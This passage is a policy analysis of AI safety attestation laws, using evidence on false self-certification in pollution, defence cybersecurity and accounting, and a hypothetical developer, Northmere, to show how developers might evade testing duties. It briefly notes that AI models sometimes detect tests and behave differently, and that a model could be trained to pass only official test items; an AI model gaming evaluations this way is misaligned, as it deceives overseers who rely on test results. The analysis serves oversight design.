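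Specific wording covers only the tests that the drafters thought of. A law could add a general statement of compliance to cover the rest, although that statement would probably influence the signer less. Drafters should also be wary of relying on their own judgment of what will work. In the study of 21 oaths, neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict the most effective ones, according to the Prague University of Economics and Business' *Management summary Research Study*. Regulators could try several versions on company officers before writing one into law.

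## How often companies certify falsely in other industries

Finding out how often companies certify falsely requires measurements that the companies don't control. The best ones are of pollution, because inspectors and satellites can check what companies report. The evidence from cybersecurity and accounting is weaker, but those industries are in some ways closer to AI safety.

The rate of false certification can be measured as a share of all declarations of compliance or as a share of violators. Suppose 10 out of 100 developers have skipped a required test, and 7 of those 10 declare that they comply, as do the 90 that ran it. Then 7 of the 97 declarations are false, or about 7%, although 70% of the violators made one. A regulator can use the first figure to judge how far to trust a declaration, and the second to judge whether the duty to declare makes violators admit violations. Most studies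 can estimate only one of these figures.

### Norwegian importers

In 2007 Norway's environmental agency started enforcing its rules on hazardous substances in goods imported from Asia, such as toys, electronics and building products. It had barely enforced them before and knew little about who was complying, so it chose at random which of about 2,000 importers to audit. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, used the results to test how honestly firms report on themselves.

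The agency carried out 534 audits by the end of 2010. In 114 of them, an official visited the firm and filled in a form about its products, its waste and its knowledge of the rules. In the other 420, the firm filled in the same form and posted it back. Officials then used the forms to judge whether each firm was breaking any rules.

At least one violation turned up in 54% of the visits but in only 30% of the self-audits. Firms were chosen for visits at random, so both groups should have broken the rules about equally often. The self-audits therefore missed about 44% of the violators that visits would have exposed. (The paper puts the gap at 80% because the rate for visits was 80% higher than the rate for self-audits.) Out of 100 firms that audited themselves, about 54 were probably in violation, but only 30 reported it. The other 70 sent in clean forms, and roughly a third of those (24) were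 wrong.

Some of these firms may have been ignorant rather than dishonest. A firm that never read the rules should still have known better, so many of its errors would count as false attestations, though not deliberate lies. Telle also notes that an inspector may spot different kinds of violation than the firm would, and the agency didn't record how serious each violation was.

The threat of punishment did not prevent this, even though Norwegian law allows up to 15 years in prison for environmental crimes and falsifying records is one of the few offences for which the agency will involve prosecutors. The agency normally starts with a warning letter and penalises only firms that fail to respond. Telle points out that firms then have little reason to learn or follow the rules until an audit catches them. This may be why letters telling randomly chosen firms that audits would become much more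 frequent had no detectable effect. Officials later found violations at 41% of the firms that got these letters and 33% of those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Firms that had actually been audited did do better. Officials found violations at 26% of firms audited the year before, compared with 41% of other firms. A visit lowered the rate by 28 percentage points and a self-audit by 12. Having to fill in the form may therefore improve a firm's conduct somewhat, even if many firms fill it in wrongly. However, nearly four-fifths of the audits were self-audits, so some firms may only have learned how to fill in the form so that it shows no violations.

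### Chinese power plants

Chinese coal plants had to meet tighter limits on sulphur dioxide from July 2014. Monitors in their chimneys recorded the concentration every hour, and the plants had to upload the readings to a public website. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the readings with measurements from a NASA satellite, which the plants could not manipulate.

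The study used readings from 256 plants in four provinces. A satellite can't easily separate plants that are close together, so the comparison used 35 plants that each accounted for at least half of the coal-power capacity within 35 kilometres. The new limit was much stricter in "key regions", which were heavily polluted and populous.

| | Limit before and after (mg per cubic metre) | Change in the plants' readings | Change in the satellite readings |
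|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 400, then 200 | −33% | −21% |
| Key regions | 400, then 50 | −51% | None |

These percentages are on the paper's logarithmic scale, where a 51% fall is about 40% in ordinary terms.

The satellite also picks up gas from other sources, so its readings should fall by less than the plants' own. In the other regions, they fell by about two-thirds as much. At that ratio, the satellite would have recorded a fall of about 33% in the key regions, but it recorded none. Karplus and her colleagues found that neither neighbouring factories nor winter heating could explain the discrepancy.

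One remaining explanation is that plant managers falsified readings or left out bad ones. Plants in the key regions sometimes stopped reporting for a few weeks, saying that their pollution controls weren't working properly, and reported much better compliance afterwards. Plants elsewhere showed no such jump. Another possibility is that plants shifted production to dirtier boilers that had no monitors, in which case even accurate readings would have given the public the wrong impression.

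The evidence for the key regions is thin. Only 190 of the 901 monthly observations came from these regions, which suggests about seven plants, and the satellite estimate is so imprecise that the real fall could have been nearly 20%. But even that would be far less than the plants' readings implied.

When the limit dropped in the key regions, these plants reported meeting it in around 50% of hours, down from 100%. But a plant can admit that it is over the limit and still understate by how much, so a regulator that treated such admissions as a sign of candour would have trusted these plants too readily.

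Tougher limits made accurate readings more embarrassing and real compliance more expensive. Falsifying data had also historically carried lower penalties than exceeding the limit. California at least sets the same cap for both, but a violator can still be better off lying.

### Volkswagen and the standard test

Repeating the official test won't expose a false certificate if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen's certificates rested on accurate measurements, but its diesel cars had software that recognised the laboratory procedure and turned up the pollution controls only while it ran. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem in 2014 by measuring emissions with portable equipment as they drove the cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

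An AI developer can have this problem without cheating. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so Northmere could run every test in its framework and report the results truthfully, and the results could still misrepresent how the model behaves when customers use it.

### Defence contractors' security scores

American defence contractors often hold military information that is sensitive but not classified. The Department of Defense (DoD) requires them to protect it by following NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 security controls. Contractors had to comply by the end of 2017, according to DIBCAC (2020), a presentation by the department's own assessors. The government did not begin a pilot programme to check their compliance until June 2019.

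Contractors mostly assess themselves. A contractor with every control in place scores 110, and each missing control subtracts one, three or five points, so a bad score can be far below zero. The contractor submits the score to a government database. DoD (2020) guidance rates confidence in this score as "Low" because the contractor generated it. Department staff carry out the more reliable assessments.

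The public evidence on what assessors found is poor. HCRS, which sells help with compliance, states that audits found errors at 75% of contractors that had claimed to meet every requirement. The figure comes from FutureFeed, another company in the same business, and both companies benefit if contractors are worried. The figure also can't show how common false scores are among all contractors if the auditors chose companies they already suspected. But other evidence suggests that full compliance was rare. Assessments published in 2019 covered contractors that knew about the rule and wanted to follow it, and found none with every control in place. In an industry association's survey from about the same time, around 45% of respondents had not read the standard, so many wrong scores were probably not lies.

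Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score* describes a contractor that knew its score on file with the government was wrong. The score on file was positive, but an assessment the company held put it at −142. The company did not correct the score until three months after the Justice Department sent it a subpoena, and it paid $4.6 million to settle. Even if a company believes an attestation when it makes it, leaving it on file can become a lie once the company learns the truth. A safety law therefore needs to require companies to correct false statements as well as ban them from making them.

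The department responded by setting up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme in 2019, under which many contractors would have needed a certificate from an independent assessor from 10 November 2026. It suspended this requirement on 13 July. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that officials feared driving companies out of defence work, and that the requirement would cost small businesses an estimated $7 billion or more. Agencies must also remove it from existing contracts, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026).

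Contractors must still meet the standard and score themselves, so for now the department is relying mainly on self-assessments, the kind of score in which it has the least confidence. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the government will carry out some evaluations during the pause, and that more than half of about 1,100 consultation responses supported the suspension. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October.

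The Cyber AB, which accredits the outside assessors, told the department that self-attestation had already failed in this industry. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but contractors have doubts too. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports on a survey in which contractors questioned their own scores. In the same survey, 63% of the contractors that had been assessed by an outsider said they passed on the first attempt, although 97% had hired a firm to help them prepare, according to MeriTalk. Most of these contractors were assessed before they had to be, so they were probably better prepared than the rest.

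A contractor that files a false score still risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which also rewards insiders who report fraud against the government. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* argues that the suspension may increase this risk, because the self-assessed score is now the main evidence of compliance.

The case against compulsory assessment depended heavily on the cost to small contractors, so it is much less persuasive for AI laws whose main duties fall on a few very large developers.

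### The software security form

The US government also tried attestation for the software it buys. In 2022 the White House told agencies to have each vendor attest that it had followed federal guidance on secure development. A standard form followed in March 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that the government also planned a central repository for completed forms.

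On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement. Its director, Russell Vought, called the policy "unproven and burdensome" and complained that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. Agencies may still use the form, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), but each decides what to ask of vendors.

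Writing for SAFECode, a software industry group, Lipner says in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly have met the guidance behind the attestation form anyway. If he is right, the form added little work for careful vendors, and its value depended on its effect on careless ones. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of the forms with what vendors did. Vought therefore had fairly good grounds for calling the policy unproven, though he had no better evidence that it had failed. Checking a sample of the statements from the start would help lawmakers who want an attestation duty to last, because they could later show whether it worked.

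### Companies that corrected their accounts

Accounting has a longer record of company certifications, but no equivalent of satellite data to check them against. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires American listed companies to state each year whether their internal controls over financial reporting, such as having a second person approve large payments, are effective. In many companies the outside auditor must attest to the controls too. The company's statement is separate from the executives' signatures on the accounts, and whether controls are "effective" is partly a matter of judgement. A serious flaw, called a material weakness, may come to light only when the company has to restate accounts that were wrong.

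In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) studied companies whose corrected misstatements they could trace to weak controls. Only 32.4% of these companies had reported a material weakness at the time. The others had declared their controls effective, as had their auditors. The share that reported a weakness fell over the years.

Companies were less likely to admit a weakness if they were large, needed outside capital, used one of the largest audit firms or paid their auditors a lot for other services. They were more likely to admit one if they were in poor financial health, had a record of problems, had recently changed managers or auditors, or had auditors who put in more effort. New managers may find it easier to be candid because they can blame their predecessors. Leading AI developers are large and need a great deal of capital, so this evidence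 suggests they would be among the companies least likely to admit a lapse.

The 32.4% figure doesn't measure the share of all section 404 statements that are false, because every company in the sample had a weakness. It also may not hold for weaknesses that never led to a correction. Some managers probably didn't know about the weakness when they filed the report, but investors who relied on it were still misled.

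*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), a later paper by Rice, Weber and Wu, examines what happened afterwards to companies that had reported weak controls before restating their accounts and to those that had not. According to the American Accounting Association's summary, *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, 134 of 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010 had reported weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not. Of those 525, 314 acknowledged once they restated that their controls had been weak.

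The companies that had given no warning fared no worse than those that had, and often better. Those that had given a warning were about 6% more likely to face SEC action, 5 to 10% more likely to face a class-action lawsuit, and 15 to 26% more likely to replace their chief executive or finance chief within a year. These comparisons control for the size and length of the misstatement and the stock market's reaction. The pattern held even where there was evidence that the misstatement was intentional.

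Rice and her colleagues think the reason is that a company can't claim it was unaware of a weakness it had already admitted. The earlier admission becomes evidence against the managers. A company that certified its controls as effective can still say it made an honest mistake.

This is a serious problem for any attestation scheme, because the economic models of the choice between admitting and lying assume that a liar who is caught is punished for the lie as well as the violation. In this sample, a false certificate seems to have added nothing to the penalty, while an honest one increased it. Suppose Northmere reports its missed weapons test, and a year later someone uses one of its models to cause serious harm. Prosecutors and victims will quote the report to show that Northmere knew its testing was unreliable. A rival that skipped the same test and didn't disclose it can plead good faith.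 Reducing the fine for the missed test wouldn't remove this disadvantage. A law could limit how others may use the admission later, or penalize the rival heavily for its false statement.

The study covers only companies that ended up restating their accounts. It leaves out any company that admitted a weakness, fixed it and never had to restate, so admitting weaknesses may still have been better for companies on average. But a manager writing this year's report can't be sure of fixing everything in time, and may care most about what happens if the company does have to restate.

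More checking might not help if it is the wrong kind. Cunningham (2025) told a congressional committee that companies had begun designing controls that were easy to audit, whether or not they worked well, and that restatements were still common after two decades. AI developers could make the same mistake by favouring tests that produce tidy records over tests more likely to find dangers.

### What an outsider could measure at an AI developer

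Companies in these industries seem to have misreported most when the truth would have hurt them and nobody was likely to check. The Norwegian importers gave very different answers to the same questions depending on whether an official came. Chinese plants used similar monitors in every region, and their readings broadly matched the satellite's where the limit was easier to meet. A stricter safety rule may therefore make developers' statements less reliable unless checking also improves, and pressure from rivals could have the same effect.

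How well anyone could check Northmere depends on what it claims.

| Northmere's claim | Closest case | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| "Staff ran the weapons test on the released version" | A contractor's security controls | Read the logs and interview the engineers |
| "The model scored below our danger threshold" | A power plant's emissions readings | Repeat the test, although the score depends on how the tester runs it |
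| "The model is as safe in use as it was in testing" | Volkswagen's cars on the road | Study how the model behaves with real users |
| "Our controls on catastrophic risk are effective" | A company's internal controls | Look for failures, which may come too late |

The danger threshold is harder to check than a limit on gas emissions. A chimney monitor and a satellite detect the same gas, and scientists broadly agree on how to compare their readings, but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. A tester can often raise a model's score by wording the questions better, letting the model search the internet or training it further on the subject. Two honest testers can therefore get different results, and a developer accused of a false claim can reply that its accuser ran a different test. Northmere could make this defense harder to use by attesting to the test procedure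 as well as the score.

It is much easier to establish whether a test took place at all. There are too few large developers for regulators to compare one random group with another, as the Norwegian experiment did, but regulators could check claims picked at random. If Northmere's framework requires forty tests, one is missing, and an inspector asks for the logs of five chosen at random, the inspector has a 12.5% chance of finding the missing test. If ten are missing, the chance of finding at least one is about 78%. Over several years and several developers, these checks would also show what share of AI developers' statements about their own testing are false, which nobody yet knows.

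## Escaping the duty without a false statement

Random checks of test logs would catch a developer that lies about its tests, but not one that arranges its work so that everything it says is true. Northmere could do this in several ways, and a ban on lying stops none of them. The table lists the main ones and the feature of the current laws that allows each.

| Route | What Northmere would do | What leaves room for it |
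|---|---|---|
| Moving the conduct | Keep its riskiest model for its own staff | Public reports on a model fall due when the developer releases it |
| Using gaps in observation | Pass the test, then go on training | The developer decides when to test |
| Not looking | Leave a worrying capability untested | Reports cover the assessments that the developer made |
| Shrinking the promise | Rewrite its framework in vaguer words | The developer writes the framework |
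| Staying under a threshold | Stop training just short of 10^26 operations | Duties begin at a fixed figure |
| Redacting | Black out awkward results | Exemptions for trade secrets and security |
| Choosing a jurisdiction | Train and use the model where no duty applies | Laws differ from place to place |

### Moving the risk inside the company

A company that wants to report a higher profit can use the judgement that accounting allows, for instance by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. It can also change the business itself by cutting research, offering discounts to pull next year's sales forward, or making more goods than it needs, which spreads fixed costs over more units and lowers the reported cost of each. In the second case the accounts are accurate, though the company may be worse run.

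Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, looked for manipulation of earnings through accounting judgements and through real operations, such as cutting advertising, at 8,157 American companies between 1987 and 2005. They estimated each company's expected figures from those of others in its industry and treated any difference as a sign of manipulation. Manipulation through accounting judgements rose until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and then fell, while manipulation through real operations did the opposite. Companies that had only just met a profit target, and so had the most reason to manipulate, made the same switch. Auditors and regulators are more likely to question an optimistic estimate than a decision to spend less on advertising.

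The data can't show that the Act caused the change, because scandals and prosecutions came at about the same time. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, repeated the analysis and extended it past 2005. Their results supported many of the original conclusions, but the trends depended on some choices of method. They also found that companies swapped one kind of manipulation for the other less after the Act than before it. It is plausible that companies switched methods after the Act, but the size of the switch is uncertain.

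Tax returns give a cleaner example. In 2011 and 2012 Ecuador's tax authority sent companies almost 8,000 notices that other records, such as their customers' purchases, showed more revenue than they had declared. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) found in *Dodging the Taxman* that most companies ignored the notice. Companies that amended their returns after being told the exact discrepancy raised their declared revenue by 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. But amending companies also claimed 96 cents of extra costs for each extra dollar of revenue, so their taxable profit hardly changed. They most often put the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which officials would struggle to verify. Some of these costs may have been genuine and others invented, so this is not a pure case of sidestepping, but it does show how pressure to correct a figure that officials can check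 can shift misreporting to one that is hard to verify.

Outsiders can check only the models that an AI developer releases. Suppose a developer's most capable model would fail the weapons test. The developer can keep that model for its own staff, release a weaker one and publish an accurate report on it. The public is safer from misuse by customers, but someone could still steal the stronger model, and staff may be using it to build its successor.

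California has partly closed this route. Frameworks there must address the risks of internal use, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from such use. The public doesn't see these summaries, and a developer that has made few assessments has little to report. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register of advanced models, but developers would have to register a model only if they planned to deploy it publicly. The register would be enforced mainly by requiring customers to check that a model is on it, which wouldn't work for a model without customers.

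A law could instead impose the duty because a model exists. Northmere would have to attest when training passed a set amount of computing, or when staff first used the model for work. Every quarter after that, it would have to state which models of that size it was running and for what purpose. The Ecuadorian results suggest asking about released and internal models on the same form, so that an improvement in one can't hide a decline in the other.

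### Testing on the right day

For many years about 600 American air-monitoring sites measured particle pollution on only one day in six. This roughly halved the cost of running a site, to about $21,000 a year by 1993 estimates. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the sampling calendar in advance.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare pollution on days when monitors took readings with pollution on the five days between readings. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had been close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when the same county's air had recently been clean. It also disappeared when a monitor shut down permanently, and there was no such pattern at sites that measured every day. Cities were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on monitored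 days. Local governments, which face penalties if their county exceeds the limit, therefore seem to have contributed to the gap.

The EPA's own inspectors later reported something similar in EPA OIG's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). At some sites that monitored one day in three, fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on average when the monitor was off. Of the sites with worse air on unmonitored days, 18% would have shown a breach of the standard if pollution on those days had counted. The inspectors found no evidence of malice at any particular site. But in at least one known case, according to E&E News' *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors*, an unnamed company or other body in Texas used data from the state to change its emissions so that a nearby monitor would detect less.

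Whoever runs a monitor can switch it off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examined a monitor in Jersey City that took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. It then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

An AI developer is like an agency that runs its own monitor, because it runs its own tests and always knows when they will happen. If Northmere's framework had promised only a weapons test "before release", last spring's test of the nearly finished version would have satisfied it without covering the two weeks of training that followed. Northmere could also test the model with strict safeguards and relax them a month later, when customers complained about refusals.

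Monitoring can leave gaps in place as well as in time. *Under the Spotlight Pollution Dynamics Around Corporate Site Visits* cites research on local governments in China that concentrated their clean-up efforts around pollution monitoring stations. A developer could likewise train its model to refuse the questions in the official weapons test and do little about similar questions outside it.

The inspectors recommended that the EPA stop circulating the calendar widely and screen its monitors against independent measurements, and the agency agreed. Keeping the calendar secret won't work on a developer that sets its own test dates. A better rule would void a test result after further training, weaker safeguards or access to new tools, until staff had repeated at least part of the test. Officials could also pick random days for an outsider to test whatever version customers are using, with questions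 the developer hasn't seen. Daily monitoring would have cost the EPA only about $12 million more a year. Full weapons tests take much longer than an air sample, so most of these checks would have to use a short version.

### Not looking

In the 1990s the brewer Coors reviewed its own operations in Colorado and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. Coors disclosed the violation to the state, which would never have known about it otherwise and used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, use the case to explain why companies avoid looking for their own violations. An investigation leaves behind documents and employees who know about the violations, which makes it easier for the state to find any that the company doesn't fix.

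Suppose a flaw in Northmere's model does $10 million of harm to the public and would cost $7 million to fix. The state has a 30% chance of discovering the flaw if Northmere has tested for it and a 15% chance if it hasn't. If the fine is $33.3 million and Northmere knows about the flaw from testing, it faces an expected fine of $10 million if it leaves the flaw unfixed, so it will pay the $7 million to fix it. If it never runs the test, its expected fine is only $5 million, so it does better by not testing, even if the test is free.

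Raising the fine for everyone would make testing more attractive, but it would also make developers spend too much on fixing trivial flaws. Pfaff and Sanchirico would instead fine companies more if they didn't investigate. In the example, a fine of $66.7 million for an untested flaw makes the expected fine $10 million whether or not Northmere tests, so it no longer gains from ignorance.

The state may not know whether a company investigated, so the paper looks for signs that the state can observe. One is how the state found the violation. Suppose that 70% of discoveries at companies that investigated involve a revealing internal document, compared with 20% at companies that didn't. The fine should then be one and a third times the harm if the state found such a document and eight times the harm if it didn't. (The paper gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the arithmetic works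 only with one and a third.) Prosecutors usually do the opposite, treating an incriminating memo as a reason for a heavier penalty. The lower fine would also reward a company for keeping its records.

Another sign is whether the company disclosed the violation itself, which would earn it a lower fine even if it hadn't fixed the problem. Their third proposal is "inverse negligence", an extra fine for any harm the company would have fixed if it had known. Northmere's $7 million flaw would qualify. The state would have to estimate what the repair would have cost, which may be difficult when the flaw is in an AI model. Some American states have instead protected companies that audit themselves. Guerrero and Innes found that limited protection tends to reduce pollution, while sweeping immunity increases it.

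Under the AI laws, a developer that looks for a dangerous capability and finds it may have to report it, delay the release and pay for safeguards. One that doesn't look can sincerely say that it knows of no such capability. The good-faith exception also requires that belief to be reasonable, which is hard to judge when experts disagree about which tests a careful developer would run.

A developer can also run only one of two kinds of safety test. One kind measures what a model knows before the developer adds safeguards, and the other measures whether the finished product refuses dangerous requests. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that most companies at the time reported only one of the two. They tested several models for both knowledge and refusal, using the finished products because they had no access to the versions without safeguards. Two OpenAI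 models, GPT-4o and o1, both answered about 70 to 75% of questions correctly on a chemistry test, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A report that gave only the chemistry scores would have made the two look equally risky.

A law could name the capabilities that every large developer must test for, with and without safeguards. For other risks, it could require each developer to list those it considered but did not test, and to explain why. Northmere would then have to write "we did not test whether the model can help to design a virus", and its chief executive might prefer to order the test instead.

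### Weakening the promise

Developers can make an attestation safer to sign by promising less. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) gives examples from the voluntary frameworks of early 2025. Meta's depended on whether a model would give "significant uplift" to someone planning an attack or "uniquely enable" it, and Anthropic's allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without adequate ones. It would be hard to prove that a company misjudged whether uplift was "significant". These passages show how much room a developer has when it drafts its own obligations, though they weren't an attempt to escape the new laws, since the companies wrote them before any state could fine them for breaking a framework.

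California and New York give developers thirty days to publish a changed framework. Northmere could therefore weaken its testing rule on Monday and release a model on Friday, while its published framework still contained the old rule.

Ayobami's answer is for the state to define risk levels by what a model can do. For example, a model would count as level 2 for autonomy if it could set up basic computing infrastructure for a web application without step-by-step help. The developer would have to take specified measures at each level. American bank regulation went through a similar change. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose which disasters to test their finances against. The Federal Reserve now supplies the scenarios, though banks may use their own models to work out the effects.

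This would make frameworks easier to compare, but it would still require some judgement, since a model would also reach a level by performing any unlisted task of equal difficulty. A list of tasks goes out of date quickly, and a developer might train its model to fail the listed ones, so the state would have to revise the list often and keep part of it confidential.

A more modest rule would let developers draft their own promises but restrict when they can weaken them. A weaker promise could apply only to models whose training began after the developer published the change. Northmere could still decide that its weapons test was unnecessary, but it would have to say so months before it knew which release the test would delay.

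### Thresholds, redactions and borders

Fixed thresholds give companies a reason to stop just below them. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, far more companies have 49 employees than 50. An AI developer that had planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25. It would use a tenth less computing, probably lose little capability, and escape the frontier duties in all three states, though not those in Europe, where the threshold is ten times lower. Developers that train far above the threshold would have to give up too much computing to do this, so it is mostly an option for those just behind them.

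Developers may also try to avoid the threshold without using less computing. California counts later training of the same model as well as the original run, so splitting the work into stages doesn't help. When a developer trains a small model on a larger model's output, it is less clear whether the total includes the computing used for the larger model. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) cites work on how developers could get round compute thresholds with federated learning, which trains a model across many separate machines or data stores.

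Ayobami would add a second tier. The duties would apply automatically above 10^26 operations, and between 10^24 and 10^26 a regulator could impose them case by case, for instance on a model built for advanced cyberattacks. This would catch small but dangerous models, including those that become possible as training methods improve. However, companies with models in that hundredfold range would be unsure whether the law applied to them, and the regulator would need a way to learn that the models existed.

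The revenue threshold is harder to escape by reorganising, since it counts the whole corporate group. But a well-funded developer that sells nothing and keeps its best model for internal research could fall outside the heaviest duties, because it has no revenue from its models. Lawmakers could count annual spending on computing as an alternative to revenue.

Redaction lets a developer meet the duty to publish while removing the most important information. The exemptions for trade secrets and security are reasonable, especially for a weapons test, but "trade secret" could become, like "Other Administrative Costs", a broad category that outsiders can't check. California requires a developer to describe and justify its redactions, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. The law could also require developers to send the full text to the regulator automatically, and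 forbid them to redact a few facts, such as whether the test took place, which version was tested, and whether the model crossed the developer's threshold.

Moving the head office to another state or country probably achieves little if the duty applies to anyone who sells in the market. Northmere would also have to give up its customers there, and leaving California, New York or the European Union would be expensive. Moving is more useful for a model that has no customers, since Northmere could train and use it wherever the rules were weakest. Zou notes that earlier studies found that polluting activity shifted between regions when regulation covered only some of them. A state can respond by requiring an attestation about all of a developer's largest models, including those it runs elsewhere, as a condition of access to its market, although enforcing this abroad would be difficult.

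### Telling adjustment from escape

Some of this conduct is what lawmakers should want. When they set a threshold, they decide that smaller models don't need the same oversight, so a developer that builds a smaller model has accepted the law's terms. Keeping a dangerous model away from customers may be the most responsible choice. Yew and Judge point out that companies have long "designed around" patents, and that a technology can protect people while also reducing a company's legal burdens. End-to-end encryption, for example, keeps messages private and spares the company from handing over messages it can't read.

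Vague promises can also be honest. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that rules which ignore what is technically feasible may exist only for show. If nobody knows how to measure a risk, a precise threshold for it would be false precision. A developer that replaces a bad test with a better one should also be free to change its framework.

The best way to separate the two is to check whether the danger the rule was meant to reduce has fallen. A factory that fits a filter pollutes less every day, while one that slows down only when the monitor is running pollutes less on one day in six. If Northmere keeps its strongest model inside the company, tests it and guards it well, the risk has probably fallen. But if it gives the untested model to thousands of staff and lets it run on the company's own systems, the risk has only moved inside the company,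 where outsiders can't see it.

Often nobody will be able to measure the danger, so the next best evidence is the timing of the change. Zou's case is persuasive because the gap followed the monitoring calendar, widened when a county was near the limit and disappeared once the monitor was gone. A regulator could look for the same pattern in developers. It would be suspicious if Northmere dropped its promise of a weapons test a week before a release that hadn't had one, or if several developers stopped training just below 10^26 operations. A change deserves more trust if the developer announced it long in advance, or if it put the developer at a disadvantage regardless of the law.

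Lawmakers could go further and ban any arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid the duty, as some countries do for tax. That would cover methods nobody has thought of yet. But it would depend on proving a motive, and a developer with a legitimate reason to train a smaller model couldn't be sure it was within the law. A duty to explain would be less intrusive. A developer would have to tell the regulator what it was changing and why before it weakened its framework, moved a large model to internal use or reorganised its training in a way that took it below a threshold. If Northmere wrote that it was dropping the weapons test for scientific reasons, and its emails showed that the reason was the release date, it would have made a false statement.

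## How AI developers have behaved under the new duties

California's law has applied since January 2026, so there is less than a year of conduct to judge. Most of the evidence comes from documents developers chose to publish, outsiders' comparisons of those documents, and information that emerged when AI models broke into other people's computers. Knowing how developers treated their promises when breaking one carried no penalty helps show whether compulsion changed anything.

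### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, guard unreleased model weights and report publicly on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. A company scored a point on a question if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero if they didn't or if the search found no documents.

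The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Early signatories tended to score higher. Scores were worst for guarding model weights, where the average was 17% and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero.

The scores measure how much of what the companies pledged an outsider could confirm, which was about half. A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had promised to do these things, not to publish proof. A company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, and some of those that scored zero hardly develop models. OpenAI's high score doesn't show that the pledge worked, since it might have done the same without it. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments,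 which included no way to monitor the companies, and suggest that signatories publish a report on each commitment after six months. California's release-day reports serve a similar purpose and are backed by a fine.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It first did so in February 2026, days after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework, the rules OpenAI uses to decide on releases. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that those rules required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project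 alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the rule. It said that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked it. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but it had explained its reading in the safety report released with the model. It had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

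Northmere's lawyers would make much the same argument about the words "final version". The good-faith exception wouldn't settle the dispute because it covers only statements, not failures to follow the framework. A court would have to decide what the rule meant. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### A second framework for the regulators

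In May OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's safety rules under the European Code of Practice. OpenAI kept using its Preparedness Framework, partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

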